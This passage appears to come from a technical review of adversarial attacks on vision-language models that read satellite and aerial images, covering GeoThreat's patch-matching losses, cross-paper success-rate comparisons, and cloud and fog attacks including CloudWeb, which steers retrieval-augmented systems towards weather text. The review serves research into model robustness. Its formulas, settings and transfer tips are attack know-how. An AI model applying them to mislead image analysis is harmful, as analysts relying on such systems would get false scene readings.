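The rows of $\tilde{Z}_{per}$ are the selected street tokens, the rows of $Z^t_{patch}$ are all the car park's patch tokens, and $d$ is the length of each token. A high value of $M_{ij}$ means that street patch *i* and car park patch *j* are already similar.

The obvious next step would be to convert each row of $M$ into weights that add up to one. But one distinctive patch of the target could then attract nearly all the street patches. GeoThreat therefore computes weights in both directions, from street patches to target patches and from target patches to street patches:

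$$P^{\rightarrow}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(M_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{j'} \exp(M_{ij'}/\tau)}, \qquad P^{\leftarrow}_{ji} = \frac{\exp(M_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{i'} \exp(M_{i'j}/\tau)}$$

It multiplies the two weights for each pair and rescales each row so that it adds up to one again. This gives a high weight only to pairs that match well in both directions. The temperature $\tau$, which Fu and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the best matches.

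This made-up example compares two selected patches of the street (a roof and a stretch of road) with two patches of the car park (a row of cars and some bare tarmac). The scores are the values of $M_{ij}/\tau$.

| Street patch | Score with cars | Score with tarmac | Weights in one direction | Weights in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 3 | 1 | 88% cars, 12% tarmac | 93% cars, 7% tarmac |
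| Road | 2 | 1.5 | 62% cars, 38% tarmac | 42% cars, 58% tarmac |

If the weights counted only one direction, both patches would mainly move towards the cars. But the cars match the roof much better than they match the road, so counting both directions shifts most of the road's weight to the tarmac. This resembles optimal transport in FOA-Attack but is looser, because it does not guarantee that every part of the car park gets its share of the weight.

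GeoThreat then uses these final weights, $P$, to compute a blend of target tokens for each selected patch, $Z_{ref} = P\,Z^t_{patch}$. In the example, the road's reference would be 42% cars and 58% tarmac. The second loss measures how far the selected patches are from their references:

$$\mathcal{L}_{per} = 1 - \frac{1}{N_\rho}\sum_{i=1}^{N_\rho} \cos\big(\tilde{z}_{per,i},\, z_{ref,i}\big)$$

with $N_\rho$ the number of patches kept. The references change from one round to the next, because the street tokens change and because GeoThreat selects the patches anew each time.

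Fu and colleagues present the second loss as the local half of the attack, but patch tokens also carry information about the whole image, so matching them transfers some of the car park's overall character. The patch scores also depend on the class token, because they use the gradient of the similarity between class tokens. The second loss could therefore help simply because it puts the same scene information into the vectors that GeoChat's language model receives.

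### Five encoders and one perturbation

GeoThreat averages both losses over the five encoders and adds them up:

$$\mathcal{L}_{joint} = \mathcal{L}^{ens}_{con} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}^{ens}_{per}$$

Fu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gives the scene term twice the weight of the patch term. If the average cosine similarity were 0.8 for the class tokens and 0.6 for the selected patches, the joint loss would be 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

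Averaging across the encoders makes the attack less dependent on the quirks of any single one. Each encoder has the same weight regardless of how many patches it uses, so one of the 25 patches kept for ViT-B/32 counts about five times as much as one of the 128 kept for ViT-L/14. However, three of the five encoders use 14-pixel patches, as do GeoChat and TEOChat.

All five surrogates are general CLIP encoders. Fu and colleagues did not use RemoteCLIP or GeoRSCLIP, although these might represent overhead scenes better. Nothing else in the algorithm is specific to overhead images. It does not use the ground sample distance and has no step for rotated objects or objects of very different sizes, so it could run unchanged on ordinary photographs. Fu and colleagues justify combining the two losses by citing a supposed difference between overhead images and photographs, but that difference does not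 appear in the formulas.

The last step of each round updates the image:

$$g^k = \mu\, g^{k-1} + \nabla \mathcal{L}_{joint}, \qquad \tilde{x}^k = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(\tilde{x}^{k-1} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g^k)\big)$$

The term $\mu\, g^{k-1}$ is the same kind of momentum that Xu and Ghamisi used. It is particularly helpful here because it smooths out some of the variation that random shuffling causes in the gradient from round to round. Each colour value then moves by $\alpha$ = 1/255 in the direction that reduces the loss, and clipping keeps it within 16/255 of its original value. A colour value that always moved in the same direction would reach this limit after 16 rounds, so most of the 300 rounds refine which values are raised and which are lowered rather than making the perturbation stronger.

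## What the experiments show about the difference from natural images

Fu and colleagues tested GeoThreat only on overhead images, so we can only judge whether these are harder to manipulate than natural images by comparing their results with those of other teams. Those teams used different images, mostly different models, and sometimes a different definition of success.

### GeoThreat and its rivals

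For the caption test, Fu and colleagues made 500 pairs of images, each with one image from UC Merced and one from SIRI-WHU, another set of labelled overhead scenes. The two images in each pair showed different types of land cover, and each served once as the source and once as the target.

The victim models had to describe each altered image in one concise sentence. Every attack had a budget of 16/255 and ran for 300 steps, and it succeeded if the similarity score was above 0.5. Each cell of the table gives two success rates in per cent, the first for UC Merced images altered to resemble SIRI-WHU images and the second for the reverse.

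| Victim | GeoThreat | SSA-CWA | FOA-Attack | M-Attack | AttackVLM, several encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.0 / 88.0 | 64.4 / 72.6 | 57.4 / 69.4 | 46.6 / 60.8 | 42.0 / 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.2 / 80.8 | 47.2 / 54.8 | 23.8 / 44.4 | 21.8 / 36.4 | 18.6 / 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.6 / 83.0 | 64.8 / 70.2 | 48.6 / 59.6 | 40.4 / 52.8 | 36.0 / 51.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0 / 70.6 | 29.6 / 39.4 | 15.2 / 24.8 | 11.8 / 20.4 | 8.8 / 18.2 |
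| GeoChat | 72.0 / 75.0 | 45.2 / 55.2 | 37.4 / 48.4 | 32.8 / 38.6 | 30.2 / 39.8 |
| TEOChat | 70.8 / 72.6 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 53.4 / 61.4 | 42.0 / 56.0 | 38.2 / 54.6 |

GeoThreat came first on every model in both directions, by at least 11 percentage points. With 500 images, the margin of error for a rate near 50% is only about four points either way, so chance doesn't explain the lead. Captions that share a phrase like "aerial view" can't explain it either, because the average similarity on unaltered images was only between 0.08 and 0.17.

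Every attack in the table did at least as well when the target image came from UC Merced, and GeoThreat did 20 points better that way on GPT-5-mini. This is possibly because UC Merced images cover little ground and often have one clear subject. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) noticed something similar with photographs in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, where successful attacks tended to have neat targets with the subject near the centre.

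Fu and colleagues also ran a classification test on ten pairs of classes from AID, with 50 images per class. GeoThreat again did best on every model. They conclude from this test that the remote sensing models, GeoChat and TEOChat, are more vulnerable than general-purpose models, but in the caption results GeoThreat succeeded more often on InstructBLIP and Qwen than on either remote sensing model.

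In one example, the models described a residential area as a car park full of cars. In another, they mistook an altered beach for a port. Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the answer showed that the models relied on the shoreline before the attack and on the open water after it. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the effect is.

### Why 12% and 95% are hard to compare

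M-Attack fooled GPT-5-mini on only 11.8% and 20.4% of the overhead images. On photographs, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* reports success rates of 95% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 94% on o1, with the same budget, number of steps and image size (224 by 224 pixels). The overhead view may not explain the whole gap, because the experiments also differ in many other ways.

One difference from the photograph experiments is the models attacked. On photographs, M-Attack succeeded only 29% of the time on Claude 3.5 and 37% on Claude 3.7. Dong and colleagues altered photographs that fooled Bard in 22% of cases, GPT-4V in 45% and ERNIE Bot in 86%. So a low success rate on one commercial model is not unusual for photographs. The closest relative of GPT-5-mini that has been tested on photographs is the full GPT-5, on which Zhao and colleagues measured success rates of 93% to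 98% for M-Attack, depending on how much reasoning they allowed the model. That makes the low rates on GPT-5-mini more striking, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the two models have the same image encoder.

The definition of success also differs. The 95% on GPT-4o counts every similarity score above 0.3 as a success. The attack looks much weaker on a stricter measure, which checks GPT-4o's description against keywords that people wrote for the target image. At least one keyword matched in 82% of cases, more than half in 54%, and all in 13%. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, reran M-Attack on 1,000 photographs with the 0.5 threshold that Fu and colleagues use, and it succeeded on GPT-4o in 60.3% of cases.

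The choice of surrogates may matter just as much. M-Attack originally used three CLIP encoders, while GeoThreat used five. Zhao and colleagues tried different pairs of encoders for M-Attack-V2, their improved version. Two encoders with 32-pixel patches gave 70% success on Claude 3.7, and two with 14-pixel patches gave 6%. On GPT-4o, the 14-pixel pair did better.

Two teams attacking the same model with the same method can get very different results. For AttackVLM computed on a ViT-g/14 encoder, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* reports a 2% success rate on GPT-4o, while Jia and colleagues report 39.7%. Jia and colleagues used the stricter threshold, which can only lower a success rate, so some other difference in set-up must explain their higher figure. Any comparison across papers could therefore be off by tens of percentage points for reasons unrelated to the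 images.

### The same attacks at the same threshold

Jia and colleagues' experiments match GeoThreat's more closely than M-Attack's do. They use the same threshold, budget, step size, number of steps and image size as GeoThreat, and two of the same victim models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The overhead columns below repeat Fu and colleagues' results in both directions and add results for AttackVLM with single encoders.

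| Attack | LLaVA, photographs | LLaVA, overhead | Qwen, photographs | Qwen, overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, ViT-B/32 | 11.3 | 2.4 / 2.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 / 12.8 |
| AttackVLM, ViT-B/16 | 31.4 | 2.4 / 2.8 | 9.7 | 13.0 / 11.2 |
| AttackVLM, ViT-g/14 | 46.3 | 4.4 / 7.2 | 26.1 | 24.6 / 28.2 |
| M-Attack | 68.3 | 21.8 / 36.4 | 52.6 | 40.4 / 52.8 |
| FOA-Attack | 79.6 | 23.8 / 44.4 | 70.7 | 48.6 / 59.6 |
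| SSA-CWA | 1.1 | 47.2 / 54.8 | 0.7 | 64.8 / 70.2 |

On LLaVA, most of the attacks did far worse on overhead images than on photographs. On Qwen, the performance of M-Attack and FOA-Attack dropped less, and M-Attack's did not drop in one of the two directions.

The AttackVLM rows are the most informative, because each involves a single surrogate encoder and both teams used the same encoder types. On Qwen, AttackVLM did about equally well on photographs and overhead images with all three encoders. On LLaVA, its success rate with ViT-g/14 was 46.3% on photographs but 7.2% or less on overhead images. If overhead images were harder to manipulate in general, the success rate should have dropped on Qwen too. Neither team explains why LLaVA differs. The prompt may have contributed, since Jia and colleagues asked for a description of any length and Fu and colleagues asked for one sentence, but Qwen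 got the same two prompts.

SSA-CWA's success rate instead rises, from about 1% on photographs to between 47% and 70% on overhead images. A jump that large more likely comes from the implementation than from the images. One possible cause is a script that scores outputs against the wrong targets, which would make nearly every targeted attack seem to fail. Zhao and colleagues mention that the SSA-CWA code reads its images in order of file name, so they took care to match each output with the target it was made for. There is no sign that Jia and colleagues mixed up the pairs, but Zhao and colleagues did get higher rates with photographs, between 10% and 26% on six commercial models, at the looser threshold of 0.3.

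In the overhead results, AnyAttack's success rates and average similarities are identical in both directions for four of the six models, which looks like a copying error. It doesn't affect the other rows.

The table also provides evidence on whether attacks on overhead images should match the whole scene and local details together. FOA-Attack matches local features and M-Attack does not. On photographs, FOA-Attack's advantage was 11 points on LLaVA and 18 on Qwen. On overhead images it was only between 2 and 8 points, rather than the larger advantage expected from Fu and colleagues' reasoning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of local matching, because FOA-Attack also adjusts the weight of each encoder as it runs and makes a second attempt if the first one fails.

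### Overhead images that a model takes for photographs

Zhao and colleagues come closest to a matched experiment. With M-Attack, the direction of the image change differs almost completely from one random crop to the next. M-Attack-V2 averages over ten crops per step, crops the target only lightly, and adds a few similar images as extra targets.

The researchers ran both attacks on overhead images from the PatternNet dataset and kept their usual photographs as targets. They expected a demanding test because overhead images have fewer distinct objects and look less like pictures on the web. The column for photographs comes from their earlier test of M-Attack-V2 with the same settings.

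| Victim | M-Attack-V2, photographs | M-Attack-V2, overhead | M-Attack, overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67% | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 97% | 97% | 91% |

M-Attack-V2 did slightly worse on overhead images than on natural ones against one model, slightly better against another, and the same against the third. If the overhead test used 100 images, like the main test, a six-point gap amounts to six images.

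This is good evidence that overhead images are no harder than natural images to push away from their real meaning. But the attack made the model describe them as everyday photographs, and an analyst who reads that a satellite image shows a child eating cake will know that something is wrong. A useful deception swaps one plausible overhead scene for another. That may be harder, because a residential street and a car park seen from above are much closer in meaning than a street and a cake, and the model has to get the specific difference between them wrong.

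The results for M-Attack fit this. It worked well on PatternNet when the targets were photographs, but in Fu and colleagues' experiments with overhead targets, it hardly did better than AttackVLM with several encoders and sometimes did worse. M-Attack crops both the target and the altered image, and Zhao and colleagues argue that heavy cropping of a target can remove the main evidence and leave mostly background. However, each crop keeps at least half of the picture, so cropping is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

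### Where GeoThreat's lead comes from

Fu and colleagues also tested reduced versions of GeoThreat on three models, altering UC Merced images and using SIRI-WHU images as the targets. AttackVLM is in the first row for comparison.

| Version | LLaVA-1.5 | TEOChat | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, several encoders | 18.6% | 38.2% | 8.8% |
| GeoThreat, whole-image matching only | 61.8% | 66.6% | 42.2% |
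| GeoThreat, patch matching only | 53.8% | 65.2% | 36.6% |
| Both, all patches matched uniformly | 64.6% | 67.0% | 42.6% |
| Both, random choice of patches | 66.6% | 67.2% | 45.4% |
| Both, patches chosen by attention | 67.2% | 68.4% | 45.6% |
| Both, patches chosen by gradient | 67.8% | 69.8% | 49.6% |
| Full GeoThreat | 73.2% | 70.8% | 50.0% |

Each half of GeoThreat, one matching only the whole image and the other only local details, beat all eight rival attacks on all three models when used alone. This contradicts the prediction that either half would be weak by itself.

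The most revealing comparison is between AttackVLM and GeoThreat with whole-image matching alone, because the two have almost the same aim. On LLaVA, AttackVLM reached 18.6% and this version of GeoThreat reached 61.8%, a difference of 43 points. Adding the patch term raised GeoThreat's result by another 11 points on LLaVA, and by 4 and 8 points on the other two models. GeoThreat therefore had roughly four fifths or more of its lead over AttackVLM without any patch matching.

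The likely source is the other two things that GeoThreat does and AttackVLM does not, which are shuffling the image in blocks and using momentum. Fu and colleagues did not test GeoThreat without them, so how much each contributes is unknown. Neither is specific to overhead images. Experiments with M-Attack on photographs suggest the same. Matching the whole image without cropping mostly failed, and rotating or shifting the image at each step helped a good deal, while changing its colours did not. The uncropped version made the altered image more similar to the target on the surrogates than the cropped versions did, but it still transferred worst, apparently because it had adapted too closely to those encoders. An attack that matches only the whole image can therefore be weak on photographs too, and moving the content around seems to fix the weakness for both kinds of image.

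Fu and colleagues also credit block shuffling for the good results of SSA-CWA, which came second in most of their caption tests. But the original method, as Dong and colleagues describe it, does not shuffle blocks, and Fu and colleagues do not mention shuffling in their own review of earlier attacks. Either they added shuffling to the version they tested, which would make it slightly different from the published attack, or their explanation is wrong.

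GeoThreat's elaborate method of choosing patches helps less than its prominence in the design suggests. Compared with choosing patches at random, it made the attack succeed on 33 more images out of 500 against LLaVA, 23 more against GPT-5-mini and 18 more against TEOChat. Against GPT-5-mini, choosing by gradient alone succeeded on only two fewer images than the full method. Since GeoThreat keeps half of all patches, and patch tokens also carry information about the rest of the image, a random half may represent the scene quite well.

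Combining global and local matching helps on photographs too. Jia and colleagues tested FOA-Attack on GPT-4o with 100 photographs, and it succeeded on 81% with both terms, 78% without the global term and 76% without the local one. Removing the local term therefore lowered success by five points, compared with 4 to 11 points in GeoThreat. That difference is too small to show whether local matching helps more on satellite and aerial images than on photographs, given the different attacks and victim models and the sample of only 100 photographs.

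### Encoders that attacker and victim share

All of GeoThreat's surrogates are CLIP encoders, and Nie and colleagues point out that most current VLMs use the same type of encoder. One of the surrogates is a ViT-L/14, as are the encoders of LLaVA, GeoChat and TEOChat, so the attacks might succeed on these models because the attacker already has almost the same encoder.

As a rough check, an attack computed on ViT-L/14 should succeed nearly every time if the victim uses exactly the same encoder and receives the image in the same form. AttackVLM, using ViT-L/14 alone, succeeded on only 11.0% and 20.8% of images against GeoChat, 4.6% and 12.2% against LLaVA, and 8.6% and 13.8% against TEOChat. Attacks computed on ViT-H/14 succeeded more than twice as often against TEOChat.

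A difference in image size probably explains part of this. When GeoChat enlarges the altered image from 224 to 504 pixels, each square in its encoder's grid is about 6 original pixels wide instead of 14. Zhao and colleagues found that shifting the image even slightly against this grid changes the gradient almost completely. A perturbation tuned to one grid may therefore have little effect on another, even if the encoders are otherwise the same.

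GeoThreat also did better on Qwen than on any of these three models, so its success doesn't depend on them. The attack might even be stronger if it weren't restricted to CLIP. When Zhao and colleagues added two surrogates of other types to M-Attack-V2, its success on OpenAI's GPT-6 models rose by 7 to 14 points.

### Whether overhead images are harder to manipulate

The evidence does not show that overhead images are harder to manipulate than photographs. It may be harder to steer a model from one overhead scene to another specific one. M-Attack and FOA-Attack did worse in that setting on LLaVA and, to a lesser degree, on Qwen. But AttackVLM, the simplest of the attacks, worked equally well on both kinds of image against Qwen, and the experiment with PatternNet showed no extra resistance.

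If satellite and aerial images are harder to attack than natural images, the difference gives little protection. In the caption test, GeoThreat succeeded on at least half of the images for every model, apparently owing more to general attack techniques than to its treatment of object details and scene context. The team that designed GeoThreat produced all of these figures and also ran the rival attacks.

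Apart from work on specially defended CLIP models, none of these experiments uses the same method to attack the same models on both photographs and overhead scenes, with targets of the same kind as the source. Such a test would need four combinations, pairing each kind of source image with each kind of target. It would need little computing, since M-Attack takes about 22 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card, or about three hours for 500 images. Fu and colleagues plan to release GeoThreat's code once a journal or conference accepts their paper.

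### Models from late 2026

The commercial models in GeoThreat's experiments, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025. Zhao and colleagues attacked newer models in an October 2026 version of their paper, but they used only photographs and only the 0.3 threshold.

| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% |
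| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% |

M-Attack succeeded much less often against the GPT-6 models than against GPT-5, while Claude became easier to attack. These rates come from 100 images each and are rather unstable. For GPT-6 Luna, the paper reports a 76% success rate for M-Attack-V2 in one place and 58% in another, apparently with the same settings. In a run with 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 53% for GPT-6 Astra, 52% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% for GPT-6 Luna.

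Reasoning about the image did not help much against the attacks. OpenAI's o3, an older model that can zoom in on parts of an image, sometimes detected suspicious details, but in one case it inspected an area it was uncertain about and still gave an answer close to the attacker's target.

Reducing the maximum change allowed to each pixel value from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 68% to 44%, and reducing it to 4/255 lowered the rate to 13%. Volunteers who knew that some photographs had been altered picked out 42% of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. Fu and colleagues tested GeoThreat only at 16/255, so its success rate with smaller changes is unknown.

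## Attacks that look like cloud, fog or warm air

GeoThreat and M-Attack change each colour value so little that a person may overlook the change. An attacker can also make much larger, visible changes if they look like weather. Satellites often photograph cloud and haze, so an analyst who sees a white patch over part of a town has little reason to suspect tampering. Fake weather should also survive processing better than fine noise, because JPEG compression mainly discards fine detail and a cloud is large and smooth.

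Cloud and fog attacks have a further advantage against VLMs. For a scene classifier, cloud is mostly an obstruction, but a CLIP encoder has learned from captions to associate clouds and fog with the words for them. Adding cloud to an image can therefore move its vector towards texts about the weather as well as away from texts about the ground.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, present CloudWeb, an attack that exploits this, and give a mathematical reason why it should work. If $s_w$ is the similarity between an image and a weather text, a perturbation $\delta$ changes it by roughly

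$$\Delta s_w \approx \langle \delta, \nabla_x s_w \rangle$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the changes in colour values, in which random noise mostly cancels out. A white veil changes the values in the same direction over a large area, so its contributions add up if the gradient is also smooth. Han and colleagues assume the gradient is smooth but don't measure it. Their argument explains why cloud should work better than random noise, but not why it should work better than a calculated perturbation like GeoThreat's.

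### Cloud and fog against older models

AdvHaze, an attack from 2021, already used synthetic haze as an adversarial perturbation. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*, applied the idea to satellite images with AdvCloud. Its victims are networks that mark the objects standing out in an image, such as ships or aircraft, pixel by pixel. AdvCloud produces a cloudy image $\hat{I}$ from a clear one, $I$:

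$$\hat{I} = I \odot E \odot (1 - M) + M$$

The mask $M$ runs from 0 for clear air to 1 for solid white, and the exposure $E$ brightens or darkens the ground. The attack starts with a random cloud, made by adding up noise at several scales. It then adjusts $M$ and $E$ over ten steps to increase the victim model's error, while a second network penalises clouds that look unnatural. The adjustments are small, at most 0.03 for the mask and 0.06 for the exposure.

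Sun and colleagues scored the detector DAFNet on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.905 on clear images, 0.825 with random clouds and 0.257 with adversarial ones, so nearly all the damage came from adjustments too small to change the cloud's general appearance. JPEG compression raised the adversarial score to 0.623, compared with 0.791 for ordinary cloudy images after the same compression. Three other detectors, which were not used to compute the attack, scored only 0.07 to 0.09 lower with adversarial clouds than with random ones. AdvCloud is therefore more like a conventional perturbation added to a cloud than an attack that relies on the cloud itself. Sun and colleagues designed it mainly to train a network that cleans images before detection.

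FogFool, from April 2026, uses much denser weather. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier weather attacks for visible noise and artificial shapes such as circles and triangles. They build their fog from Perlin noise, a standard computer graphics method that lays a grid over the image, gives each corner a random direction, and smoothly blends the influence of the four nearest corners at each point. A single layer has blobs of only one size, so FogFool adds together six layers, each twice as fine and half as strong as the one before.

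The attack then mixes this fog pattern $C$ with the image:

$$x_{adv} = 0.6\,(0.8\,C + 0.2) + 0.4\,x$$

Only 40% of each colour value comes from the original image. FogFool next changes $C$ in 20 steps of 1/255, following the victim model's gradient and blurring the pattern slightly after every step. Together, the steps can change a colour value in the final image by at most 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 9.6 levels out of 255. So FogFool also combines a large random pattern with a small calculated one.

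Zhuang and colleagues tested FogFool on eight scene classifiers. With the random fog alone, most of them kept over 90% of their usual accuracy. When the attacker could inspect the classifier, the optimised fog fooled it on 96.8% of UC Merced images and nearly all NWPU images. FogFool also worked when the attacker chose in advance which wrong label the classifier should give.

The transfer results are more mixed. Zhuang and colleagues computed the fog on three networks and tried it on five others. On NWPU it succeeded 83.7% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the best of seven rival attacks. On UC Merced the figures were 51.6% and 50.6%, and FogFool's small lead came from its result on AlexNet. Several rivals did better on three of the other four networks. The rivals were also limited by a perturbation budget, which FogFool does not have, and random fog would probably have caused some of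 the errors counted as FogFool's successes.

FogFool withstands some image-processing defences better than others. On ResNet50, JPEG compression cut its success rate from 96.6% to 30.1%. AutoAttack, a conventional method, still succeeded 28.1% of the time after the same compression. Smoothing the image was much less effective against FogFool, which still fooled DenseNet121 68.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for AutoAttack.

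The attacked models all label images from a fixed list of scene types, and Zhuang and colleagues removed "cloud" from NWPU's list so that it could not count as a correct answer for images with added fog. The wrong labels were usually other kinds of terrain. ResNet50 tended to label images as golf courses and DenseNet201 as rivers, while all the networks mistook chaparral for forest.

### CloudWeb changes what a system looks up

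CloudWeb, from May 2026, attacks a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up text before it answers. This lets a VLM draw on captions, land-use notes or disaster reports that were not part of its training. A CLIP-type model, the retriever, encodes the user's image and compares it with every text in a collection. The system then passes the closest texts, the image and the question to a second VLM, the generator. Han and colleagues prompt the generator to use both the image and the retrieved texts.

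If the retriever finds texts about clouds instead of an airport, the generator starts from misleading evidence. The attacker changes only the image. CloudWeb needs a copy of the retriever and suitable weather texts beforehand, but retrievers such as GeoRSCLIP and RemoteCLIP are free to download.

Five numbers define each cloud: its severity, its opacity $\alpha$, the strength of the overall haze $\beta$, the softness of its edges and a seed for its random texture. From these CloudWeb creates a smooth mask $M$, which is high where the cloud is thick, and a colour field $C$. It applies the haze first and the cloud second:

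$$H = (1-\beta)\,x + \beta\, C, \qquad x_\theta = \mathrm{clip}\big((1 - \alpha M) \odot H + \alpha M \odot C\big)$$

For example, a dark roof might have a value of 77 out of 255, and the attack might use a cloud colour of 230, 10% haze and an opacity of 0.8. The haze alone raises the roof's value to 92. The cloud raises it further, to 147 where the mask is 0.5 and to 202 where the mask is 1. GeoThreat could have raised the same value only to 93.

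### How CloudWeb chooses a cloud

CloudWeb scores each candidate cloud with a sum of five terms, and a lower total is better. In the formulas, $v$ is the vector of the cloudy image, $t$ stands for the vectors of weather texts and $s$ for those of texts that fit the original scene. The first two terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{tar} = -\tau \log \sum_{t} \exp\Big(\frac{v \cdot t}{\tau}\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{src} = \tau \log \sum_{s} \exp\Big(\frac{v \cdot s}{\tau}\Big)$$

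The target term rewards similarity to the weather texts, and the source term penalises similarity to the scene texts. With $\tau$ at 0.07, the sums give more weight to the closest texts, which suits the attack because one weather text near the top is enough.

The image could still move towards the weather texts without any of them overtaking the scene texts, so a third term compares them directly:

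$$\mathcal{L}_{rank} = \mathbb{E}_{t,s}\big[\,0.02 - v \cdot t + v \cdot s\,\big]_+$$

The brackets with the plus sign turn negative values into zero. If a weather text scores 0.27 and a scene text 0.26, the weather text leads by 0.01, half the required margin, so the pair adds a penalty of 0.01. The last two terms keep the mask smooth and its average close to 0.18, so that the attack cannot just paint the image white. The target and ranking terms each have a weight of 1, the source term 0.3, the area term 0.1 and the smoothness term 0.05.

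CloudWeb searches for a high-scoring cloud with differential evolution, which needs no gradients. It starts with eight random settings. In each of eight rounds, it creates a candidate to replace each setting by taking another setting, adding half the difference between two others, and mixing some of the resulting numbers with those of the existing setting. The candidate replaces the existing setting if it scores better. After each round, CloudWeb also tries two small variations on the best cloud so far. In total, it tries 88 clouds per image (8 + 64 + 16), which takes about 43 seconds on one graphics card.

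The evolutionary search for the cloud's shape is close to trial and error, because the seed is only a label for a random texture and neighbouring seeds give unrelated clouds. But the search can refine the cloud's strength, which matters a great deal. In Han and colleagues' tests, about 41% of images retrieved weather text. Reducing opacity lowered that share to 8%, and reducing severity lowered it to 12%. Removing the target term from the score lowered it only to 38%.

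### Blur disrupts retrieval, but only cloud brings up weather

Han and colleagues took 100 queries from each of seven datasets and checked whether any of the five texts closest to each query was about the weather. The table gives the percentage of queries with at least one such text. The unoptimised cloud column is for clouds rendered by the same method but without the search.

| Retriever | Unaltered | Blurred | Unoptimised cloud | CloudWeb | Cloud made for GeoRSCLIP |
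|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRSCLIP | 0.71 | 0.86 | 16.43 | 43.29 | 43.29 |
| RemoteCLIP | 0.86 | 0.71 | 6.43 | 8.57 | 18.14 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 9.71 | 12.86 | 23.29 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 22.14 | 39.29 | 32.86 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.43 | 1.57 | 11.29 | 19.86 | 26.86 |

Blurring the image changed the top five texts for more than 99% of queries on every retriever, but the new lists almost never included text about weather. The full collection holds over 100,000 texts, many of them near-duplicates, so even a small change in an image changes which texts are closest to it. A changed list is therefore poor evidence of an attack, and the share of lists that include weather text is a more useful measure.

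By that measure, GeoRSCLIP looks about five times as vulnerable as RemoteCLIP (43.29% against 8.57%). Their training captions may explain part of the gap. RemoteCLIP's come mostly from object labels, which rarely include the weather, while GeoRSCLIP's are more varied.

The last column shows that clouds CloudWeb chose for GeoRSCLIP made RemoteCLIP return weather text for 18.14% of queries, more than twice the 8.57% for clouds chosen for RemoteCLIP itself. Clouds chosen for GeoRSCLIP also worked better on OpenCLIP and the smaller OpenAI model than clouds chosen for those models. Han and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens the attack, but their figures support this for only one of the four retrievers. More likely, 88 attempts are too few to find the best cloud, and a better search would raise several of these numbers. An attacker who does not know which retriever a system uses could do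 quite well by choosing clouds for GeoRSCLIP.

The attack's effect also depends on the type of image. With GeoRSCLIP, the attack brought up weather text for 83% of the queries from RSVQA-LR, a set of low-resolution satellite images, compared with 20% of those based on UC Merced. UC Merced's images are close-ups, and their distinct objects may keep the retrieved text close to the original scene. In one failed attack, for example, the cloud changed the results for a baseball field, but the closest texts still described baseball fields. Over water, the retriever sometimes interpreted the white patches as reflected sunlight.

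The collection of texts also affects the results. When Han and colleagues reduced it to 10,000 texts, GeoRSCLIP's rate fell to 19%, and the larger OpenAI model's fell from 39% to 4%. The attack can only bring up texts that are in the collection, so it is less likely to succeed when few of them describe weather.

The attacker has limited control over which weather appears. In a separate test with three target types, GeoRSCLIP retrieved the intended type for 19% of queries when the target was cloud, 7% for smoke or mist, and 2% for fog or haze.

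CloudWeb still works after strong JPEG compression, resizing or mild blur. Between 37% and 43% of queries retrieved weather text, about as many as without any processing. AdvCloud and FogFool lost much of their effect under compression, presumably because they depend on small calculated adjustments. CloudWeb makes no such adjustments and relies entirely on the visible cloud.

### From retrieved text to a wrong answer

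Han and colleagues measured the effect on answers using only the 303 queries for which GeoRSCLIP had retrieved weather text. Qwen2.5-VL, the most affected of six generators, newly mentioned weather in 172 of its 303 answers (56.77%). That is about 25% of all 700 queries, a better estimate of how often the whole attack works. The same calculation gives 17% for LLaVA-1.6, 15% for InstructBLIP and 12% for LLaVA-1.5. These shares of the 700 queries are minimums, because the generators were not run on the other 397, where the visible cloud might also have prompted some mention of weather.

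It is unclear how much of the effect comes from the retrieved text. The generator also receives the cloudy image, so it could mention the cloud without any retrieved text about it. Han and colleagues selected the 303 queries based on the five closest texts, but the generator receives only the closest three. Weather text ranked first for about 204 of the 700 queries, so the generator may have received no weather text for up to 99 of the 303 selected.

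Visible cloud alone seems to have a weaker effect than CloudWeb. With random noise clouds, weather appeared in 4% of LLaVA-1.5's answers and 15% of InstructBLIP's, compared with 28% and 35% with CloudWeb. But the random clouds look different from CloudWeb's, and the comparison used 303 queries on which CloudWeb had already succeeded. A cleaner test would give the generator the cloudy image with the original texts, and then the original image with the weather texts.

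### When the image really does look cloudy

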